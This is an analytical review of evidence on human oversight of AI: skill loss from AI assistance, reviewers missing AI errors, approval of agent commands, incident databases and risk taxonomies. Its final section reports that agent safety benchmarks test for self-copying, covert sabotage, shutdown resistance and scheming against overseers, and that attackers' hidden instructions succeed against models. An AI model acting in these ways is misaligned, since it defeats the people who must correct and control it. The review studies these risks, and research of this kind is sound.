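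The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (p = 0.01). The paper describes the gap as 17%, although 4.15 out of 27 is about 15 percentage points. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some members spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The score gap was largest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can find and diagnose errors in code and are the part of the quiz closest to supervising AI-written code. However, Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare question types. They think the group without AI did better because its members ran into more errors and had to fix them.

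Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants who had it write all their code averaged 39%, seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, and two who had it write the code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and their members chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been more motivated or better at learning. The randomized comparison shows that access to AI reduced learning on average, but not that asking better questions would have prevented this.

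The trial has other limits as a test of deskilling. Most participants had programmed for at least seven years, and they failed to gain a new skill rather than losing an old one. They worked on the tasks for at most 35 minutes and took the quiz straight afterwards, so the trial can't show what happens over months. The assistant was a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with agents, which require less thought from the user, but they did not test one. Tamkin works for Anthropic, and Shen did the research as an Anthropic fellow. Their result is awkward for a company that sells coding tools, which makes it somewhat more credible.

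*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports similar evidence from an experiment in which participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help available on request, then alone again. Those who requested help did worse once it was gone, and people requested it more often when it cost them less. Participants chose whether to ask for help, so those who asked may also have differed from the others in persistence.

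*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest website, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use in a person's practice record were associated with slower growth in skill, except among users linked to the rosters of two elite competitions, the International Olympiad in Informatics and the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC). Among newcomers who reached the ICPC, those whose records shifted further towards AI use tended to do better without AI. The paper's explanation is that competitions that ban AI select for people who use it to add to their practice rather than replace it. The data can't rule out other explanations, but an employer could apply the same idea by testing engineers without AI before letting them supervise an agent.

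### Catching wrong suggestions

Skill and attention matter for oversight only if they help people catch the system's errors. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized experiment on how well 2,784 online workers caught such errors. Each worker saw ten tables of company greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure that supposedly came from an AI, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written these figures themselves, so they could control which ones were wrong. They scored only the workers' answers for the last seven tables, where four of the figures were wrong.

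Half the workers had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. This extra work led them to reject fewer suggestions. They let more wrong ones through, but their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group, because they also rejected fewer correct ones. This difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues accounted for the workers' characteristics and the time they spent.

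Two sets of approval decisions can be equally accurate but not equally safe, because some mistakes do more harm than others. Rejecting an agent's harmless command might waste a minute, but approving a harmful one might destroy a database. An approval screen that lets users approve with one click but asks them to explain a rejection could lead to more harmful approvals, even if the share of correct decisions stays the same. The screen's designer would then be partly responsible for what looks like the user's over-reliance.

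Workers with a more favourable view of AI missed more errors, a pattern described in the paper's abstract as "dangerous overreliance". This finding is weaker than the one about extra work because only 1,230 of the workers had completed the survey of attitudes, and researchers can't assign attitudes at random, so something else about these people might explain the difference. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no clear difference. It also didn't matter whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong. This is some evidence against the idea that early success quickly makes people careless, though three correct answers are a much shorter record than months of reliable service.

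The type of error mattered much more. Workers caught 82% of the suggestions with a wrong digit or similar slip, but only 31% of those that broke the rules for which emissions count. This suggests that reviewers need to understand a task to supervise it, as the argument about deskilling assumes. But the experiment compared easy errors with hard ones, not reviewers who had kept their knowledge with reviewers who had lost it. It also had no group without AI suggestions, so it can't show whether the suggestions made people worse at the task.

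Human oversight looks considerably worse when people approve agents' commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks with an agent. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. By comparison, the weaker reviewer in the earlier payment example caught half of the faulty runs.

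The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which fits approval fatigue. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Those who reached 50 requests may have been faster and less careful from the start. Even early in a session, about five in six testers approved the command, so fatigue can't explain most of the failures.

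The testers may have been less careful than engineers at work because they were using a test environment and had no projects of their own to lose, although they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic also published the study to support a product change that replaces most human approvals with an automated check. These are reasons to doubt the exact figure, but the true catch rate would have to be several times higher for routine approval to count as a strong safeguard.

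### How experienced users supervise agents

Data from ordinary use are harder to interpret. In the same article, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests and takes this as a sign that many are clicking by reflex. But the approval rate alone can't show inattention, because a careful reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 99 of every 100 commands were harmless. Users push back more on broader questions, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, either because they pay more attention to plans or because plans more often need changing.

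Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that as users gained experience with Claude Code, they more often let it run without manual approval, but they also interrupted it more often. If they had simply become complacent, they would have interrupted it less. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, which ends when it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.

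Anthropic concludes that experienced users change how they supervise, from checking every action beforehand to stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and it could even be better oversight, because someone who doesn't have to answer dozens of routine requests has more attention left for the important ones.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it seems. A user who approves each action has little reason to interrupt the agent, because refusing approval also stops it. Once the user turns on automatic approval, interrupting becomes the main way to stop the agent, so the rate could rise even if the user is paying less attention. Users also interrupted for different reasons. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had already had enough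 help. The technology news site The Decoder interpreted the same figures to mean that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

The study also compares users with different amounts of experience, and those who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the beginning. Some of the increase in automatic approval may only reflect users changing a default setting they disliked. Most importantly, the data don't include how many harmful actions users failed to stop, so they can't show whether oversight improved or declined.

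Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Over the same period, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Some of the drop in interventions was probably justified, since an agent that makes fewer mistakes needs fewer corrections.

Among customers using Anthropic's models through its API, humans were involved in some form in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Complex tasks have more steps, which makes approving each one less practical, but a reviewer's judgement is also likely to matter most on these tasks. Claude itself classified the actions, and Anthropic could not see whether customers had people check the work later.

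### Warranted reliance in breast cancer screening

Distinguishing warranted reliance from over-reliance requires comparing outcomes, as a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening did. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results from nearly 106,000 women. Half had standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan. For the other half, AI determined whether one or two radiologists should read each scan, and it also marked suspicious areas.

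Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got a negative result (the specificity), so the extra detections did not come with more false alarms. The AI group had 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screenings, and the group screened without AI had 1.76. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of more than 20% with AI, the limit the researchers had set in advance.

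The radiologists in the AI group had less reading to do because AI sent some scans to only one of them. Measured by the number of human checks, oversight weakened, but detection improved. A taxonomy that treated every reduction in human involvement as a risk would classify this programme as more dangerous, when the evidence suggests it was safer. Using AI also seems to have been warranted for the inexperienced Norwegian doctors, who found more polyps with it than without it.

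Reliance on AI can be warranted on average but excessive in particular cases. Suppose 1,000 women in each group had cancer. At the trial's rates, screening would find 805 cases with AI and 738 without it, a gain of 67. That gain could consist of 97 cancers that radiologists would otherwise have missed, minus 30 that they would have caught without AI's false reassurance. The programme would still be worth adopting, but better training or a different display might prevent some of the 30 misses. To find out whether such misses occur, researchers would have to examine the cases in which AI was wrong.

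Gommers and colleagues did not set out to test how well the radiologists performed without AI afterwards. The Swedish results concern performance with AI and the Polish results concern performance without it, so they don't contradict each other. A hospital could see better detection while the software is working and worse detection when it fails. How much the worse detection matters depends on how often doctors have to work without AI, and on whether they need their unaided skill to notice when the software is wrong.

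### The links that researchers have inferred

The largest gap in the evidence concerns whether people who learn less when they use AI also catch fewer of its mistakes. Experiments have measured the weaker learning and, separately, how often reviewers miss AI errors, but researchers have to assume a link between the two. The debugging questions in Shen and Tamkin's quiz make this link likely for programmers, but people taking a quiz know to look for errors, whereas a supervisor has to notice one among many routine requests.

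*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why the gap in evidence persists. Controlled studies can measure whether people are learning, but not at the scale of current AI use. Companies' usage data cover that scale, but show how people apply existing skills, not whether they are gaining new ones. The paper adds that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale. Anthropic's research is split the same way between a trial of 52 programmers and data on millions of agent interactions.

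Evidence that failed oversight then leads to harm is also limited. Anthropic had a model grade Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained harm that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was about as serious as deleting rows from a live database. Human approval therefore did not prevent all such harm, but flagged sessions are not typical, and the data don't show whether these users had once been better at spotting danger. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared to be irreversible, so people can probably undo many of the mistakes they miss. For colonoscopy, the harm is inferred from earlier research that links higher detection rates to fewer later cancers and deaths.

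The case for linking human-side and system-side risks is therefore stronger for attention than for skill. When a reviewer approves an agent's dangerous command without reading it, the reviewer's inattention helps cause the unsafe action, and the study of testers suggests that this could happen often. A taxonomy can therefore reasonably link its entries on over-reliance and unsafe agent actions. Deskilling could plausibly contribute to unsafe actions too, but the taxonomy should label that link as an inference.

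A company with enough engineers could test the whole sequence up to the point of harm. It could randomly assign half of them to use an agent for most of their work for six months, and the other half to use it for only some of theirs. Both groups would then supervise the same agent in a copy of a live system, with the same planted errors. The company would test the engineers' debugging without AI at the start and end to see whether the heavy users had lost skill, and use the supervision exercise to see whether they missed more errors. If they missed more errors but had not lost skill, inattention would be the more likely cause, and shorter sessions or fewer requests might help more than retraining.

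## How well the categories work in use

Carefully defined categories are of little use if people can't apply them consistently or if relevant cases go unreported. Unreported cases are the bigger problem for deskilling, while failures by AI agents tend to be recorded in categories too broad to distinguish them.

### Coverage in MIT's source documents

The documents behind the MIT AI Risk Repository give a first indication of which risks writers notice. MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, reported that 76% of the 43 frameworks analyzed in 2024 covered system safety, but only 41% covered human-computer interaction. In 2025, when the repository had grown to 65 documents, Slattery and colleagues put the shares at 75% and 49%. The repository's December 2025 update gave no new shares.

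MIT added 22 documents between the two analyses. Assuming it didn't recode the first 43, we can calculate from the percentages that about 14 of the additions covered human-computer interaction and about 16 covered system safety. The newer documents therefore seem to neglect human-computer interaction much less than the older ones did.

The comparison also favours system safety, because a document counts if it mentions any risk in a domain, and system safety has six subdomains while human-computer interaction has two. The subdomain figures for 2025 look different:

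| Subdomain | Share of documents |
|---|---|
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | 56% |
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals | 48% |
| 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% |
| 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | 32% |
| 7.2 Dangerous capabilities | 25% |
| 7.6 Multi-agent risks | 5% |

More documents cover over-reliance than cover dangerous capabilities or interactions among agents. Someone who saw only the domain figures could easily conclude the opposite.

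### Why skill loss seldom becomes an incident

The AI Incident Database gives totals for 988 incidents with MIT labels and lists the five largest domains. Subtracting their totals leaves 40 incidents for the other two domains combined.

| MIT domain | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 283 | 29% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 261 | 26% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 219 | 22% |
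| Misinformation | 109 | 11% |
| Privacy and security | 76 | 8% |
| Human-computer interaction, and socioeconomic and environmental harms | 40 | 4% |

Human-computer interaction therefore accounts for at most 4% of these incidents, although about half of the source documents discuss it. Incidents of autonomous action are also hard to identify. Of the 261 system safety incidents, 253 are in subdomain 7.3, which leaves eight for everything else in the domain, including AI systems that pursue their own goals. Subdomain 7.3 covers agents that delete databases along with any other AI system that performs unreliably, so its total doesn't show how many incidents involved agents.

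The MIT AI Risk Initiative's incident tracker has since grown to 1,600 classified incidents, according to its *How is AI harming us?* Misuse is still the largest domain and system safety the second largest. The initiative also reports that the most common purpose of the AI systems involved is making deepfake videos.

The small number for human-computer interaction is weak evidence that over-reliance is rare, because the database can miss cases. TIME points out that journalists cover only some incidents and people submit only some of those to the database. The definition of an incident can also exclude gradual harm. For example, AIAAIC, another public repository, requires a "sudden" event that becomes public, according to the definition quoted in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025).

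*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a rule of this kind can exclude. Its dataset of AI incidents, built from news reports, includes a report only if it identifies a main actor, an AI system, a type of incident, and a time or place. In a sample of 2,000 articles about AI, 600 concerned risks, but only 193 of those described a specific event. The other 407 were general discussions. The rule is sensible, because without such details nobody could tell whether two articles describe the same event. But it would exclude most articles about doctors losing their skills, because these are usually general discussions.

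In the Polish colonoscopy study, no single examination could be singled out as the incident, even if AI caused the whole decline in detection. A patient whose doctor missed a growth cannot know whether the same doctor would have found it a year earlier. By contrast, when an agent deletes a database, the database has an owner, the deletion happened at a specific time, and there is usually a log of it.

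The choice of taxonomy changes the count too. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* describes a 2024 study that used a DeepMind taxonomy to classify cases from the same database. Most of the incidents arose in the interaction between people and AI, and harm to human autonomy and integrity was among the most frequent kinds. The two classifications were made from the database at different dates, but that probably explains little of such a large gap. A more likely reason is that MIT's labels give each incident only one domain. If a pensioner loses her savings to a deepfake of her grandson, MIT's label will be misuse, while a taxonomy with a separate question about human interaction would also record that she trusted the video.

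*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that general incident databases don't require contributors to record how an agent failed, so this information can be missing. The registry does require it, and matches each record to an entry in OWASP's list for agents where one fits.

### Whether reviewers choose the same labels

The automatic MIT labels in the AI Incident Database come from two requests to a Claude Sonnet model. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) explains that the first request summarizes the reports on an incident and assigns the risk categories. The second rates the severity of the harm and leaves out commentary from the original reports, which had contributed to errors. In spot checks, about 20% of incidents seemed to have a severity rating one or two points away from a human's.

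The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more formal check. Two experts independently classified ten incidents and then agreed on labels, which the researchers compared with those from eight models. The experts often disagreed about severity, where their agreement was 0.31 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). On domains and subdomains, most models matched the agreed labels about as often as the experts had matched each other.

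This result is encouraging for automatic labelling in general, but it doesn't show how well labelling works for over-reliance. The test used only ten incidents, so changing one label moves the agreement rate for domains by 10 percentage points. The researchers chose one incident from each domain and a second from each of the three most common domains, so the test included only one case of human-computer interaction.

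Agreement was higher in larger tests, but the conditions were easier. Two researchers on Wang and colleagues' team independently coded 139 incidents by failure mode, and their agreement ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 depending on the mode. Because they had already refined the definitions together in more than sixteen rounds, the result shows that the scheme's designers can apply it but doesn't establish whether a newcomer could.

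Zhang and colleagues had experts label 2,285 incidents with categories based mainly on MIT's, and agreement was 0.74. However, the experts were reviewing labels that a language model had suggested, so some of their agreement could be due to automation bias. The model that then labelled the full dataset did worst on rare categories. Its score for subdomains, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and wrong labels, was 0.58 when every label counted equally and 0.37 when every subdomain counted equally. Neither human-side subdomain was among the six most common, so their counts are probably less reliable than those for fraud.

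### Scenarios from 2,078 job tasks

Researchers can try to anticipate gradual harm that incident reports may miss. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents at work. The study began with 2,078 computer-based tasks from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. The tasks came from 209 jobs in 20 industries and included diagnosing acute conditions that could rapidly worsen.

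For each task, the researchers asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, for up to five ways using an agent could go wrong. The prompt described Weidinger and colleagues' three layers, which the team had extended to cover agents, their goals and their surroundings. The model produced 8,356 scenarios and labelled each by layer, severity, and whether the agent assisted a worker or did the task alone.

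The team then tried to fit the scenarios, along with 222 real workplace incidents and 11 agent failures from another study, into the taxonomy from *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. They added categories where none fitted. The resulting taxonomy has 15 categories in four groups. The last column of the table shows the share of each category's scenarios in which the agent assisted a worker.

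| Group | Category | Share of scenarios | Agent assists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent execution | Erroneous actions | 30.6% | 69% |
| Agent execution | Defective outputs | 8.0% | 57% |
| Agent execution | Discriminatory outcomes | 4.2% | 26% |
| Agent execution | Manipulative behaviour | 0.1% | 38% |
| Human | Capability erosion | 21.3% | 97% |
| Human | Physical risks | 5.6% | 32% |
| Human | Psychological and social risks | 4.1% | 88% |
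| Human | Employment displacement | 1.0% | 1% |
| Organizational | Operational failures | 8.9% | 17% |
| Organizational | Reputational risks | 6.2% | 28% |
| Organizational | Financial losses | 5.8% | 9% |
| Organizational | Strategic failures | 3.5% | 19% |
| Societal | Societal functioning risks | 0.4% | 12% |
| Societal | Environmental and ecosystem risks | 0.4% | 3% |
| Societal | Geopolitical and security risks | None | – |

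The last category has no generated scenarios because the researchers created it from real incidents.

These shares measure what a language model wrote, not what happens in workplaces, as La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge. The prompt included an instruction to consider human interaction as well as capability and wider effects, so a large number of human-side scenarios was almost guaranteed. A different prompt or a stronger model could have produced different proportions.

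To check whether the scenarios were believable, the researchers recruited 45 workers from ten of the jobs, and each rated ten scenarios about their own job. The average plausibility score was 4.03 out of 5. But workers in the same job rated the same ten scenarios, so the check covered about 100 different ones. A second language model rated all 8,356 scenarios, with a higher average of 4.81. A plausible scenario can still be very rare, so neither score is evidence that the shares reflect how often these scenarios happen.

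The scenarios are more useful for showing what a category would have to contain. Under capability erosion, 1,420 of the 1,782 scenarios describe workers who stop questioning, checking or independently judging what the agent produces. This is closer to over-reliance than to the deskilling that the category's name suggests. Refresher courses would not address most of these scenarios, because a worker can keep a skill and still not use it to check the agent.

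The 97% figure could also mislead readers into thinking that a company can avoid skill loss by automating a task completely. A finance department that hands all its invoices to an agent will lose the ability to check them at least as quickly as one whose staff still take part. The figure may only mean that the model tended to mention skill loss when a worker was still present in the scenario.

Of the erroneous actions, 45% were at the capability layer, 51% at the human-interaction layer and 4% at the systemic layer. The most common type was an agent misreading data, context or someone's intentions. The model rated 88% of erroneous actions as high or critical in severity, but 79% of capability erosion as limited. A company that sorted its risk register by severity would therefore put capability erosion near the bottom, even though reviewers who have stopped checking are one reason an agent's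 mistake can become serious.

La Malfa and colleagues also compared their categories with ten earlier classifications, including MIT's and AIR 2024. Nine of the ten fully covered discriminatory outcomes, and seven fully covered physical risks. Only two fully covered erroneous actions, and none fully covered operational or strategic failures. This is some evidence of a gap, in line with what Eticas found for agents. However, the researchers were looking for their own workplace categories in documents often written for other purposes. One of the ten, for example, is a taxonomy of harms from speech generators, where a company's strategy is hardly relevant.

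### The test with 26 workers

The same researchers tested whether people could use the categories. They recruited 26 workers in software engineering, data science, design, healthcare and finance. Each classified five scenarios, some generated and some from real incidents, under three taxonomies: the new one, the generative AI taxonomy it extends, and MIT's. This gave 130 classifications per taxonomy.

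Under MIT's scheme, 52% of classifications went into the system safety domain. La Malfa and colleagues call this domain a "catch-all" and left the scheme out of their head-to-head comparison for this reason. A doctor in the study complained that the scheme emphasized the technical failure over the danger to patients.

Some of this crowding was to be expected. The scenarios were all about agents, and many described an AI system making a mistake, for which system safety is a correct label. MIT's scheme also has only seven top-level categories, while the others have 15 and 12. The workers used a version with 23 subdomains, and MIT has since added a 24th for multi-agent risks. Even so, the incident database has a similar problem one level down, in subdomain 7.3. A company that used MIT's labels to assign agent failures to teams would probably need to divide that subdomain further.

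The evidence that the new taxonomy is better is much weaker. Workers rated it 5.75 out of 7 for ease of use and the generative AI taxonomy 5.46. They preferred the new one in 54 comparisons and the older one in 30, with 46 ties. The difference in ease of use was statistically significant, but the test treated the 130 ratings as independent, even though each worker gave five of them. The success rates of 97.7%, 96.2% and 96.9% for the three taxonomies differ by only one or two classifications.

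La Malfa and colleagues also had an interest in the outcome, since they designed one of the taxonomies. They hid the names and randomized the order, which reduces the risk of bias. But many of the test scenarios came from the same process as those used to build their taxonomy, which gave it an advantage. Two workers could also find a taxonomy easy to use but put the same scenario in different categories, and none of the main results measures how often that happened.

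### Benchmarks for autonomy and control

Categories can also help people find tests. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) sorts 40 agent safety benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026 into ten risk categories. Six benchmarks had autonomy and control as a main focus, and nine had multi-agent risks. None had robustness as a main focus, although seven covered it in part. The first author assigned the categories and used language models to look for errors, so there was no independent human check.

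Robustness benchmarks are lacking, even though "lack of capability or robustness" is the largest subdomain in the incident database. Five benchmarks partly cover this gap because they focus on tool misuse and unsafe actions, which would include many accidental deletions. But no benchmark concentrates on whether an agent behaves the same way when someone rewords a request, or on how an early error spreads through a long plan.

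The six autonomy benchmarks test whether agents can copy themselves, sabotage work covertly, resist shutdown or scheme against their overseers. All six run in sandboxes, and only one had passed peer review by early 2026. Five measure safety but not whether the agent does useful work, so an agent that refused every task could look very safe on them. Small changes in the setup can also change the results greatly. In one benchmark, removing one tool cut the rate of scheming from 59% to 3%.

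Li and colleagues compared twelve models on four benchmarks to see whether the benchmarks agree. Claude Opus 4.6 had an unsafe score of 6% on a test of harmful requests, but on another test, attackers' hidden instructions succeeded against it every time. Grok 4.20 had the worst score on harmful requests, at 74%, but the best on hidden instructions, which succeeded 40% of the time. Agreement among the four rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, below the average of about 0.25 for four unrelated rankings.

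This result shows that a model's safety ranking on one risk does little to predict its ranking on another. The tests may still be sound, because refusing a criminal's request and ignoring a hidden instruction are different abilities. Two of the benchmarks test the same risk, hidden instructions, but ten of the twelve models scored zero on one of them, so that benchmark could hardly rank the models. None of the four benchmarks focuses on autonomy and control, so the result doesn't show whether the six benchmarks in that category would rank models similarly.

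Li and colleagues define autonomy and control risks as the loss of meaningful human oversight. That oversight depends on the supervisor as well as the agent, but the six benchmarks test only the agent's abilities and tendencies. A company choosing an agent to run its servers could use the category to find a shutdown test, but it would have to check separately whether its engineers would notice when a shutdown was needed.
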